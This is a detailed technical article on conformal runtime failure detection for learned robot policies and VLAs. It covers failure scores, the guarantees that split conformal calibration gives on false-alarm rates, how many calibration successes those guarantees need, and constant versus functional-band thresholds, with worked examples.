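# Conformal runtime failure detection for learned robot policies and vision-language-action models

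## Learned robot policies, their failures and the job of a runtime monitor

Conformal runtime failure detection is a family of methods for detecting that a robot's attempt at a task is going wrong while the robot is still working. The robots run on learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images, joint positions and sometimes a written instruction into motor commands. A policy outputs a command in every situation, even when the command is useless, so a second program, the runtime monitor, runs beside it. At each step, the monitor computes a failure score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets that threshold so that alarms interrupt successful attempts no more often than a chosen rate.

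Work on detecting failures in current kinds of policy starts around 2024. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) monitored policies trained for single tasks. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine failure scores that need no recorded failures. *SAFE* (2025) extended failure detection to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that follow written instructions across many tasks.

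### How a learned policy produces actions

Most of these policies come from imitation learning. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and the recordings pair each observation with the action the operator took. Training then adjusts the network until it gives the operators' actions high probability. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, write the goal as maximising the average of

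log π(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | recent observations, prompt),

where the a's are the coming actions and the prompt is, in the simplest case, the instruction. A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and learns to control robots from demonstrations of many tasks.

The formula covers several actions at once because most policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and execute only the first part before predicting again. According to *FailureSpot* (2026), the VLA π0 predicts 50 actions and the related π0-FAST predicts 10; both execute five and then re-plan. Two successive π0 chunks therefore overlap for 45 steps, and a monitor can compare the two predictions for each of those steps. OpenVLA, an earlier model, predicts one action at a time, as seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

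Often several different actions are correct, which roboticists call multimodality. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the demonstrations contain both. A network that predicted the average would steer the robot into the obstacle. This is the main reason for using generative models, which sample one action chunk from a distribution of plausible ones.

A diffusion policy learns to remove noise added to recorded action chunks. At run time, it starts from random noise and denoises it step by step into a chunk. A flow-matching policy instead learns a velocity field v. It draws x(0) from a Gaussian distribution and follows dx/ds = v(x, s, observation) from s = 0 to s = 1 to produce the chunk x(1). Different starting noise can produce different chunks, so sampling repeatedly from one observation shows how much the policy's plans vary.

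Autoregressive VLAs work more like a language model. OpenVLA divides the range of each of its seven action values into bins, treats each bin as a token, and emits the tokens one after another, each with a probability that depends on those before it. π0-FAST emits tokens for a compressed frequency representation of the chunk. Some policies have no distribution to sample. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the seven VLAs tested in *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), computes a single continuous chunk by regression. A monitor that relies on the spread of sampled actions or on token probabilities therefore suits only some policies.

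### How small errors become failures

A policy's actions determine what it observes next. If the gripper closes a few millimetres off centre, few demonstrations contain that grip, so the policy's next chunk of actions is based on less data and is more likely to be wrong. An error there takes the robot even further from the demonstrations.

Small errors can add up quickly over an episode. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and never recovers from an error. An error at step t then spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps of an episode of length T, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most εT(T + 1)/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, that bound is about 20 steps. A policy that recovered immediately from every error would spoil 0.2 steps on average. Real policies fall between these two cases, since demonstrations often include some recoveries.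 Agia (2026) concludes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that monitors that check single inputs and outputs do not fully capture failures caused by several errors correlated in time.

Even a very simple task can fail in many ways. Xu and colleagues show six failed episodes of one policy whose only task was to put a square piece on a peg. In two of them the piece slipped out of the gripper, once early and once late. In three it ended up tilted on the peg, once upward, once downward and once only slightly. In the last the robot never picked it up. Xu and colleagues conclude from this variety that nobody can list the failures in advance, and they build their monitor from successes alone. *SAFE* instead trains on recorded failures.

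Policies trained on the same data can also fail at different points of the same task. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained several VLAs on the same 100 demonstrations and tested them on closing a laptop with a real robot. G0.5 touched the lid and began to lower it in all 25 trials, but got it halfway down in only one. MolmoAct2 nearly closed the lid in 24 trials and completed the task in seven. MolmoAct2's failures are harder for a monitor to detect, because its failed and successful attempts probably look much alike until the last moments.

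Policy failures are difficult to eliminate just by adding demonstrations. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models, wrote that training on demonstrations alone easily gets a robot to succeed half of the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain, failing

An unfamiliar situation, an uncertain policy and a failed task are different things, and each can occur without the other two. A situation is unfamiliar, or "out of distribution" (OOD), when the current observation differs from the training data. Uncertainty concerns the policy's output, for instance how widely its sampled action chunks scatter. Failure concerns the task's outcome, such as the square not being on the peg when time runs out.

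A policy can produce steady output and finish its task even when the scene is unfamiliar. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the textures of the table and background in a simulator, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 92.4%. Any of the successful episodes in which successive action chunks also agreed would be an example. Success is less common in a case from Xu and colleagues, where a robot trained to clean up spills with white and grey towels only occasionally succeeds with a green one.

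A policy's samples can be widely scattered even in a familiar scene. When a robot faces an obstacle like those in its demonstrations, half of its sampled action chunks may go left and half right, and either route works. Agia and colleagues point out that trouble starts when the robot jitters between the two. Statisticians call scatter aleatoric when it reflects real variety in the data, as it does here, and epistemic when it comes from too little data. A batch of samples does not show which kind it is.

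A policy can fail with little novelty or scatter for a monitor to detect. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a real robot with four objects in one fixed arrangement and six possible instructions. The policy, VLA-Adapter, made the same motion whatever the instruction and never succeeded, even with the original wording. Fei and colleagues saw similar behavior in simulation. When they replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction, policies tended to fetch the soup as before, and success fell almost to zero.

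Unfamiliarity, uncertainty and failure do overlap in practice, and most failure scores rely on that overlap. When Fei and colleagues moved the camera, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. But the effect of a given change depends on the policy. In tests by Chen and colleagues, motion blur left UniVLA with 2.3% of its normal success rate and TBD-VLA with about 68%. A measure of how strange the image looks cannot, by itself, account for that difference. *SAFE* also argues that because VLAs are meant to take on new tasks, a monitor that treats every unseen task as a failure defeats their purpose. Unfamiliarity and uncertainty are best treated as proxies for failure, useful only to the extent that they separate failed episodes from successful ones.

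### From a score to an alarm, and how to grade it

Xu and colleagues split the monitor into two stages, and *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* do the same. In the first stage, a function turns the observation, the action chunk or the policy's internal features at step t into a failure score s_t. The second stage computes a threshold η_t, which may be constant or vary with time, from the scores of a calibration set of held-out episodes. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where s_t > η_t. Either stage can be changed without changing the other. Conformal prediction is used only in the second stage, to limit how often successful episodes trigger the alarm. How many failed episodes trigger it depends on how well the score separates them from successful ones.

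This section uses ten invented episodes, with a constant threshold of 0.60, to define the usual measures. "Failure onset" is the step when the decisive mistake becomes apparent.

| Episode | Outcome | Highest score | First alarm (step) | Failure onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.20 | none | – |
| 2 | success | 0.30 | none | – |
| 3 | success | 0.35 | none | – |
| 4 | success | 0.45 | none | – |
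| 5 | success | 0.50 | none | – |
| 6 | success | 0.70 | 40 | – |
| 7 | failure | 0.40 | none | 90 |
| 8 | failure | 0.65 | 120 | 100 |
| 9 | failure | 0.80 | 60 | 70 |
| 10 | failure | 0.90 | 30 | 50 |

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful episodes with an alarm at any step, here one in six (16.7%). The *detection rate* is the share of failed episodes with an alarm, here three in four (75%). Papers often call these the false positive rate and the true positive rate.

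*Balanced accuracy* averages the detection rate and the share of successful episodes that raise no alarm, here (75% + 83.3%)/2 = 79.2%. It is more informative than plain accuracy when failures are rare. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right in 95% of episodes, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

These figures depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold of 0.38, the monitor catches all four failures but raises false alarms in half the successes, and balanced accuracy falls to 75%. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) measures how well the score separates failures from successes without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. The table holds 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the failed episode scores higher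 in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance. A monitor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly, because someone has to choose the threshold, usually without having seen future failures.

*Detection time* is the step of the first alarm in a failed episode, averaged over the detected failures: (120 + 60 + 30)/3 = 70. This average can mislead because it omits episode 7, so a monitor that catches only the early failures looks fast. It is also slightly earlier than the mean onset of the three detected failures, step 73, even though the alarm in episode 8 came 20 steps after the mistake.

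### Benchmarks and present success rates

A few simulated benchmarks recur in this literature. LIBERO is a collection of tabletop tasks. Most papers use four of its suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (also called LIBERO-10), which have ten tasks each. LIBERO-Plus creates 10,030 variants of those tasks by changing seven factors, including camera position, lighting, instruction wording and the robot's starting pose. LIBERO-MOR applies 22 disturbances, from blurred images to delayed commands, at three strengths. Robomimic provides single tasks such as Square, the peg task described above. SimplerEnv recreates scenes from well-known real-robot datasets in simulation.

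Policies have little room left to improve on standard LIBERO, where the model in *TurboVLA* (2026) succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 trials. They have more room on the shifted versions, though less than before. In 2025 Fei and colleagues found that success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera or starting pose. By October 2026 the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% over all of LIBERO-Plus and 96.2% under changed starting poses, but only 60.9% when the camera moved. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model with no training beyond standard LIBERO scored 96.75% there and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. Difficulty matters as much as the kind of change. The policy in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) went from 90.5% on the mildest level of LIBERO-Plus to 56.3% on the hardest. Chen and colleagues tested seven VLAs, which scored 79% to 97% on clean episodes and 40% to 63% on disturbed ones.

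Success rates on real robots vary more. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. Nguyen and colleagues ran a harsher test. After training on 100 demonstrations per task, the best policies averaged 82% to 94% on three robot arms, but none completed any task on a humanoid. No system exceeded 13% in any task category when it had no task-specific training and local evaluators at 124 sites made up the tasks. Much of the gap between that 13% and π0.7's 60% to 80% comes from who chose the tasks.

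General-purpose models are now used as robot policies alongside VLAs. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra issue gripper commands directly. It succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on ten simulated tasks, compared with 18 for π0.5, a successor of π0. It succeeded in only 13 of 50 trials on harder two-armed ones.

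The policy's success rate affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. If a policy succeeds in 976 of 1,000 episodes, about TurboVLA's level on LIBERO, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 49 false alarms and at most 24 true ones. Most of its alarms will be false even if it misses no failures. With a policy that succeeds 13% of the time, the same monitor will raise six or seven false alarms per 1,000 episodes and up to 870 true ones. But calibrating the monitor for that policy takes many episodes, since collecting 100 successful ones requires about 770 attempts.

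## What the conformal threshold guarantees about false alarms

The builder of a monitor can choose its false-alarm rate, such as the 5% in the calculation above, before the robot starts work. Split conformal prediction makes this possible by ranking scores from a calibration set, which contains only successful episodes of the finished policy. The method is called "split" because one part of the data trains the failure score and a separate part sets the threshold. It assumes nothing about how the policy works or how its scores are distributed, so it suits large neural networks.

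### The rank argument

Scores at neighbouring steps of an episode are similar, so the steps cannot be treated as independent data points. Limiting the alarm rate per step would also help little, because a monitor that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise at least one alarm in 99.4% of 100-step episodes. The solution is to represent each episode by its highest score, M. With a constant threshold η, the monitor raises an alarm during the episode exactly when M > η.

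Let M₁, …, Mₙ be the highest scores of the n successful calibration episodes, and let a be the false-alarm rate the builder will tolerate. The builder computes

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and sets η to the k-th smallest of the n values. If k is larger than n, there is no such value, and only a monitor that never raises an alarm is certain to meet the limit.

The proof requires the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent episodes from the same distribution always satisfy this. Now add a new successful episode with highest score Mₙ₊₁. Any of the n + 1 episodes could equally well have been the new one, so, ties aside, Mₙ₊₁ is equally likely to take any rank from 1 (the lowest) to n + 1. It exceeds η only if its rank is k + 1 or higher, and there are n + 1 − k such ranks. Therefore

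P(alarm at any step of a successful episode) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ a,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − a). Ties can only lower this probability, since an alarm requires a score strictly above η.

For example, the highest scores of the six invented successes in the earlier table range from 0.20 to 0.70, and the second largest is 0.50. These six values divide the number line into seven intervals, and a seventh success's highest score is equally likely to fall in any of them. A threshold of 0.70 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1/7, or 14.3%, and a threshold of 0.50 gives 2/7. If the builder tolerates a rate of 20%, then k = ⌈5.6⌉ = 6 and the threshold is 0.70.

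The guarantee holds even if the score cannot distinguish failures from successes. A monitor that gave each episode a random number would still meet a 5% limit on false alarms, but it would detect only about 5% of failures.

### Sentinel's proposition

Agia and colleagues appear to have been the first to apply this argument to diffusion policies. Their monitor, Sentinel, samples a batch of action chunks each time the policy plans. It then measures the statistical distance between the new batch and the previous one over the steps that both cover. The failure score is the running total of these distances.

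Proposition 1 in Agia and colleagues' paper assumes that the successful calibration episodes and the new successful episode are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, the probability that the running total passes the threshold at any point in the new episode is at most δ, their symbol for the tolerated rate a. The proof adds only one step to the rank argument. Because a statistical distance is never negative, the total never falls, so an episode's highest score is its last. They therefore calibrate on the final totals.

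The proposition covers only this score. Sentinel also has a vision-language model judge a video of the robot, and stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm. Agia and colleagues claim no guarantee for the combination, whose false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two separate rates. When two simulated robots closed boxes of familiar sizes, the action score raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs, the vision-language model in 11%, and the two together in 14%.

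### How many successes a 5% limit takes

With n = 50 successful calibration runs and a = 5%, k = ⌈48.45⌉ = 49, so the threshold is the second-highest calibration score and the average false-alarm rate is at most 2/51, or 3.9%. With n = 19, the threshold is the highest score and the average rate is exactly 1/20, or 5%. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a 5% rate. With ten, for example, even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only 1/11, or 9.1%.

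Published calibration sets fall on both sides of this line. Agia and colleagues used 50 successes for each simulated task but only ten for their real-robot task, pushing a chair. On that task, the action score raised a false alarm in one of ten successful test episodes. This result is consistent with a wide range of false alarm rates, since a standard 95% confidence interval for one in ten runs from 0.3% to 45%.

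In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) calibrated on 20 successes per real-robot task. At that size k = ⌈19.95⌉ = 20, so the threshold is again the highest score, and it remains so up to n = 38. One unusually high-scoring success can therefore set the threshold, and Seligmann and colleagues warn that one outlier can greatly reduce the number of failures detected.

Their results for a task called Mixer show how large the loss can be. With the policy π0.5, a score that measures disagreement between successive action chunks separated failures from successes well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.85 (1 is perfect). At the calibrated threshold, it raised no false alarms but detected only 17% of failures.

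A threshold that varies with time leaves even fewer episodes for the ranking. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) start with 100 demonstrations for each of their own two tasks and use half for the failure score. They split the remaining 50 again, using some to estimate the score's average course over an episode and the rest to set how far above that average the threshold lies. Only this last group, a few tens of demonstrations, counts as n. Xu and colleagues, who also use time-varying thresholds, had far fewer calibration episodes on real robots than in simulation.

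### An average over calibration sets

The 5% limit applies to the false alarm rate averaged over every calibration set the builder might have collected. The builder has only one set, and the threshold it gives may be too low to keep false alarms within 5%. For continuous scores and independent episodes, the chance of this can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

Let q be the level that exactly 5% of all successful episodes would exceed. With n = 50 the threshold is the second-highest score, and it falls below q when at most one of the 50 calibration scores lies above q. The probability of that is

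0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.077 + 0.202 = 0.279.

So about 28% of calibration sets give a monitor whose actual false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. The same calculation for calibration sets of other sizes gives the following.

| Calibration successes | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | highest score | 9.1% | 60% | 35% |
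| 20 | highest score | 4.8% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | second-highest | 3.9% | 28% | 3.4% |
| 100 | fifth-highest | 5.0% | 44% | 2.4% |

The true false-alarm rate is more likely to exceed 5% with 100 successes than with 50, because the rule for 100 uses almost the whole 5% allowance, while rounding leaves some slack at 50. More data makes a large excess less likely, but the true rate can still be slightly above the target.

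Agia and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%. On boxes of familiar sizes, their three ways of computing the distance between batches gave rates of 5%, 6% and 10%. They had expected such departures because they could run only a few repetitions.

Seligmann and colleagues drew their calibration episodes at random from the successful test episodes, so the calibration episodes and the remaining successes were about as close to exchangeable as they can be in a robot experiment. Yet the false-alarm rate of their chunk-disagreement score ranged from 0% to 25% across six tasks and two policies. Some of that variation is noise, because each task had roughly 80 episodes and few successes remained for testing.

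The worst case was π0.5 on a task with a drawer. The chunk-disagreement score raised false alarms in 25% of successful runs, and a second score, which compares the policy's internal features with those from its training data, did so in 12%. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold, so its false alarm rate was 33%.

A builder who wants more assurance about one particular monitor can choose a higher threshold. If the threshold is set to the highest score among 59 successful calibration rollouts, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for only 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, of calibration sets. However, the monitor then detects fewer failures, and a single outlier can again determine the threshold.

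### A bound for the detector actually built

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, wanted this stronger kind of assurance from the start. They ran a fixed policy, either for flying a drone past obstacles or for grasping objects, in N training environments and recorded where it failed. From these records they trained failure predictors. Their method, PAC-Bayes, produces a probability distribution Q over predictors rather than a single one. It compares Q with a distribution P chosen before seeing the training data. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

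expected error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved Q from P. The expected error is the probability that a predictor drawn from Q will be wrong in a new environment. Here δ is the share of training sets for which the bound may fail, not a false-alarm rate. For all other training sets, the bound holds for the specific Q that training produced. A conformal guarantee needs the extra binomial step to support a similar statement about a single calibration set.

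This approach needs much more data. Even if training left Q unchanged, the square-root term with δ = 5% would add 24 percentage points to the training error at N = 50, 6 points at N = 1,000 and 2 points at N = 10,000. It also needs recorded failures, because the error counts missed failures as well as false alarms.

A single error rate that combines false alarms and missed failures can hide a poor false-alarm rate. For a policy that succeeds 13% of the time, a total error of 10% could consist entirely of false alarms, which would interrupt 77% of successful runs. Farid and colleagues give a similar warning about unbalanced data and derive separate bounds for the two kinds of error.

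Farid and colleagues considered conformal prediction as an alternative. They noted that it assumes only exchangeability, which is weaker than independence, but objected that it gives no high-probability guarantee for the specific predictor in use. They considered a version with that guarantee computationally intractable except in very simple settings. The binomial calculation shows that a single threshold on one number per episode is simple enough. If the goal is only to limit false alarms, conformal calibration with a stricter threshold therefore gives the high-probability guarantee from far fewer episodes.

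### How the assumptions break

The proof assumes that the threshold uses the correct rank k, that the calibration episodes were not used to build the score, and that the policy and the mix of tasks and conditions stay the same after calibration. Experiments often violate one of these assumptions, and the effects range from a slightly wrong false-alarm rate to an alarm in every episode.

Using the wrong rank usually does the least harm. Many people would take the plain 95th percentile of the calibration scores, without the n + 1 correction. With 50 successes, that is the 48th value instead of the 49th, and the average false-alarm rate rises from 3.9% to 5.9%. With 20 successes, it is the 19th value instead of the 20th, and the rate doubles from 4.8% to 9.5%. Agia and colleagues use the correct rank in their proof but describe a plain 95th percentile in their experiments. Rolland and colleagues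 say they use the uncorrected version and that, with so few episodes, the chosen level is only indicative.

In their experiments, Rolland and colleagues use the tolerated rate a more as a tuning parameter than as a limit on false alarms. Their headline results average over values of a from 0.80 to 0.95, which nominally allow false alarms in 80% to 95% of normal episodes. They also report that a = 0.05 flagged 0.2% to 3% of normal steps, but the share of episodes with a false alarm can't be calculated from the share of steps. A test episode in their table-setting task lasts about 640 frames, so 0.2% averages just over one frame per episode. That could come from one brief alarm in every episode or a long burst in a few.

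Reusing the same data to build the score and set the threshold is more dangerous. Suppose the score is the distance from the current observation to the nearest one in a stored set of successes. If the threshold is set on those same successes, every calibration score is zero, and any new episode triggers an alarm. Agia and colleagues avoided this in the distance-based scores they tested by comparing each calibration episode only with the others. This removes most of the problem, although the proof requires a score fixed in advance. Rolland and colleagues meet that requirement by fitting the score and setting the threshold on separate demonstrations.

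Retraining a policy changes its scores, so the builder needs a new calibration set each time. Human demonstrations can't replace the policy's own runs in that set, although they would save the work of running the policy. When Agia and colleagues calibrated on demonstrations, false alarms increased significantly. They attribute this to the policy's small errors, which add up and make even its successful runs look abnormal compared with the demonstrations.

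Agia and colleagues also removed some successful episodes from the calibration set by hand, for instance when the robot jittered. This was reasonable, because a monitor calibrated on jittery episodes would accept jitter. But the guarantee then covers only the kind of success they kept. If 10% of future successes are of the kind they removed, and the monitor flags all of them, the false-alarm rate over all successes could reach 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

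The false-alarm rate can change with the mix of tasks, even when nothing about the robot changes. Suppose a calibration set covers ten tasks equally and the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. One task could have a rate of 50% and the other nine a rate of zero. A customer who used the robot only for that task would see half of its successful episodes interrupted, although the guarantee held for the original mix.

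New conditions can raise the false-alarm rate far more, depending on the score. Agia and colleagues calibrated several monitors on boxes of familiar sizes, then tested them on boxes of different sizes. One score compared camera images with those from the calibration episodes, using features from CLIP, a network trained on images and text. Its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 100%. The action score's rate rose only from 6% to 7% with one of the distance measures. The guarantee covered neither result because the new episodes were not exchangeable with the calibration episodes. The action score's rate stayed low because the policy's planned actions were still consistent in successful episodes.

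Xu and colleagues saw the same problem on real robots. With thresholds calibrated under familiar conditions, most of their scores did worse once the starting conditions changed, and some flagged nearly every successful episode. Thresholds calibrated on successes from the changed conditions worked better, but a builder can collect those successes only after learning what has changed. They add that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

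## Thresholds that stay constant and thresholds that change during an episode

The rank argument gives one threshold for the whole episode, but the failure score of a successful episode rarely stays level. It may be low while the arm crosses empty space and high while the gripper closes on an object. A constant threshold has to be above the usual peak at the grasp, so it can miss a failure at a point where scores are usually lower. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) observed in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that their scores varied considerably within an episode and were often lowest at the first step. Both their group and Xu and colleagues therefore tried thresholds that change with the score's usual level over the episode.

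### Four rules

Four rules appear in this literature. As before, a is the tolerated false-alarm rate, and k is the rank that the conformal formula gives.

| Rule | What the monitor tracks | Threshold | Limits false alarms per episode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, highest score | the current score | k-th smallest of the successes' highest scores | yes |
| Constant, accumulated score | the sum of all scores so far | k-th smallest of the successes' highest totals | yes |
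| Functional conformal band | the current score | the successes' mean curve plus a calibrated margin | yes |
| Per-step quantile | the current score | a separate quantile of the successes' scores at each step | no |

The first three rules have the same guarantee because each reduces an episode to one number: its highest score, its highest running total, or its largest scaled distance above the mean curve. The rank argument works for any such number, provided the builder fixes its definition before looking at the calibration episodes. The argument does not apply to the per-step rule, which does not rank whole episodes.

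The accumulated score, which Sentinel uses, never falls, so a long enough episode may pass the threshold even if nothing unusual happens at any step. The simplest example is a timer, which adds 1 at every step and has the k-th smallest duration among the successes as its threshold. It limits false alarms as well as any other score does, and it catches most failures in which the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found that accumulated scores worked much better on tasks where failures last much longer than successes, and concluded that these scores detect failures mainly by their length.

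### Why a limit at each step is not enough

Small false-alarm rates at each step add up over an episode. With a 5% rate at each of 20 independent steps, about 64% of successful episodes (1 − 0.95²⁰) would trigger at least one alarm.

Real scores are not independent from step to step. At the opposite extreme from independence, the same 5% of episodes would score high at every step, and the false-alarm rate would stay at 5%. Most monitors have a false-alarm rate between the two extremes, and the per-step rule does not let the builder choose it.

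Stricter limits at each step would restore the guarantee but require many more successful calibration episodes. With 20 steps, the builder could allow 0.25% at each, and the total could not exceed 20 × 0.25% = 5%, regardless of how the steps depend on one another. A conformal threshold at 0.25% requires at least 399 successful episodes, compared with 19 for a 5% limit on the highest score. With 100 steps, the limit at each step would be 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999.

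Römer and colleagues describe their per-step threshold as a quantile of the calibration scores in the main text, but in the appendix as the mean score at that step plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple comes from the normal distribution (1.64 for a 5% target rate), so the second version may miss its target even at a single step if the scores are skewed. For example, 7% of values from an exponential distribution would exceed the threshold meant for 5%.

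### Building the functional band

Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini developed the functional band for data in which each observation is a whole curve. Xu and colleagues apply it to the curves of failure scores over an episode. They first split the successful calibration episodes into two groups.

The builder uses the first group to set the band's shape, computing the mean score μ_t at each step and a modulation function m_t, which determines how the margin above the mean varies over the episode. Xu and colleagues use two versions of m_t. One is 1/T at every step of an episode of length T, which puts the threshold a fixed distance above the mean curve. The other is the largest distance at step t between the mean and any curve in the group, excluding the most extreme curves, which makes the band wider where successful episodes differ more from one another.

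The second group sets the band's height. For each episode in it, the builder computes

D = the maximum over t of (s_t − μ_t)/m_t,

where s_t is the failure score. If the second group has n episodes, h is the k-th smallest of their n values of D, and the threshold is

η_t = μ_t + h·m_t.

A new successful episode's score stays at or below this threshold at every step exactly when its D is at most h. The mean and modulation come from other episodes, so the rank argument applies to D. The band is therefore a constant threshold on a rescaled score.

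An invented example has three steps: reach, grasp and lift. The first group contains three successful episodes, with scores (0.1, 0.4, 0.1), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8, 0.3). Their mean is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the largest distances from it at each step are (0.1, 0.2, 0.1). The second group contains four more successful episodes.

| Episode | Reach | Grasp | Lift | Scaled deviations | Largest (D) |
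|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0, 0.5, −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1, 1.5, 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0, −0.5, 2 | 2 |

With a tolerated rate of 20%, k = ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so h = 2 and the thresholds are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4. A constant threshold calibrated on all seven successes would be 0.9.

Suppose the robot drops the object while lifting it, and the scores are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The band raises an alarm at the third step, where its threshold is 0.4, but the constant threshold of 0.9 misses the failure. The band does worse on a failed grasp that scores 0.95, which exceeds the constant threshold but not the band's threshold of 1.0.

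The appendix of Xu and colleagues' paper prints the deviation as μ_t − s_t, which measures how far a score falls below the mean, but an upper threshold has to account for how far scores rise above it. With the printed sign, the four values of D in the example become 1, 0, 1 and 0.5, so h is 1 and the thresholds fall to 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3. Episodes 3 and 4 would then trigger alarms, although both are successes from the calibration set. This error would tend to set the threshold too low for the many failure scores that cannot go below zero and have high peaks but shallow dips. The sign may be only a misprint, since the main text correctly describes a band that limits high scores.

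Römer et al. and Rolland et al. instead use the absolute value of the deviation. This keeps the guarantee but makes the threshold slightly conservative, because a successful episode with unusually low scores can raise it.

Only the second group counts towards n. In simulation, Xu and colleagues had 523 to 693 episodes in that group for their flow-matching policies. On real robots they had 12 to 23, and five of the eight settings had fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% limit. With 12 episodes, even a threshold set at the largest deviation only guarantees an average false-alarm rate of at most 1/13, or 7.7%.

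### Two comparisons with different winners

Xu and colleagues compared a constant threshold with a band for one score, Sentinel's measure of action consistency. The constant threshold is the original version and applies to the score's accumulated total. They used four simulated tasks: putting a square on a peg, passing a hammer between two arms (Transport), assembling a frame (Toolhang) and moving a can to a bin. In a second version of each task, the camera jumped up 10 cm during the episode.

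| Task | Average completion step | Weighted accuracy, constant → band | Average detection step, constant → band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 151 | 0.38 → 0.76 | 352 → 119 |
| Square, moved camera | 195 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 373 → 118 |
| Transport | 469 | 0.43 → 0.45 | 655 → 313 |
| Transport, moved camera | 484 | 0.72 → 0.46 | 638 → 241 |
| Toolhang | 480 | 0.26 → 0.37 | 662 → 295 |
| Toolhang, moved camera | 505 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 675 → 304 |
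| Can | 116 | 0.31 → 0.22 | 384 → 306 |
| Can, moved camera | 116 | 0.26 → 0.05 | 386 → 208 |

Xu and colleagues report that the band did better on 13 of these 16 measures. Eight of the 13 are detection times, which any lower threshold would also shorten. Weighted accuracy rose in five settings and fell in three.

Their weighted accuracy is unusual because it weights the detection rate by the policy's success rate, and the share of successes without an alarm by the failure rate. On Square, where the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time, the score therefore depends mostly on the detection rate. The band must have raised that rate from at most 43% to at least 72%. On Can with a moved camera, the same formula implies that the band caught fewer than 7% of failures.

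With the constant threshold, the average alarm came after the average completion time in all eight settings. On Square, completion took 151 steps on average (standard deviation 20). A 200-step timer would therefore have interrupted few successful episodes and gone off about 150 steps before the average alarm from the accumulated score. With the band, the average alarm came before the average completion time in every setting except the two with the can.

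Römer and colleagues tested three kinds of threshold on five tasks. Their monitor, FIPER, uses two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for scattered actions, and raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds at the same step. If each threshold alone keeps the false alarm rate at or below a, so does the combination, because FIPER raises an alarm only when each score alone would also raise one. In the table, detection time is a fraction of the maximum episode length.

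| Threshold | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Functional band | 72% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Per-step | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

On its main metric, which gives more credit for earlier detections, FIPER scored 0.65 with the per-step threshold, 0.62 with the band, and 0.61 with the constant threshold. On balanced accuracy, which ignores timing, the per-step threshold tied with the band.

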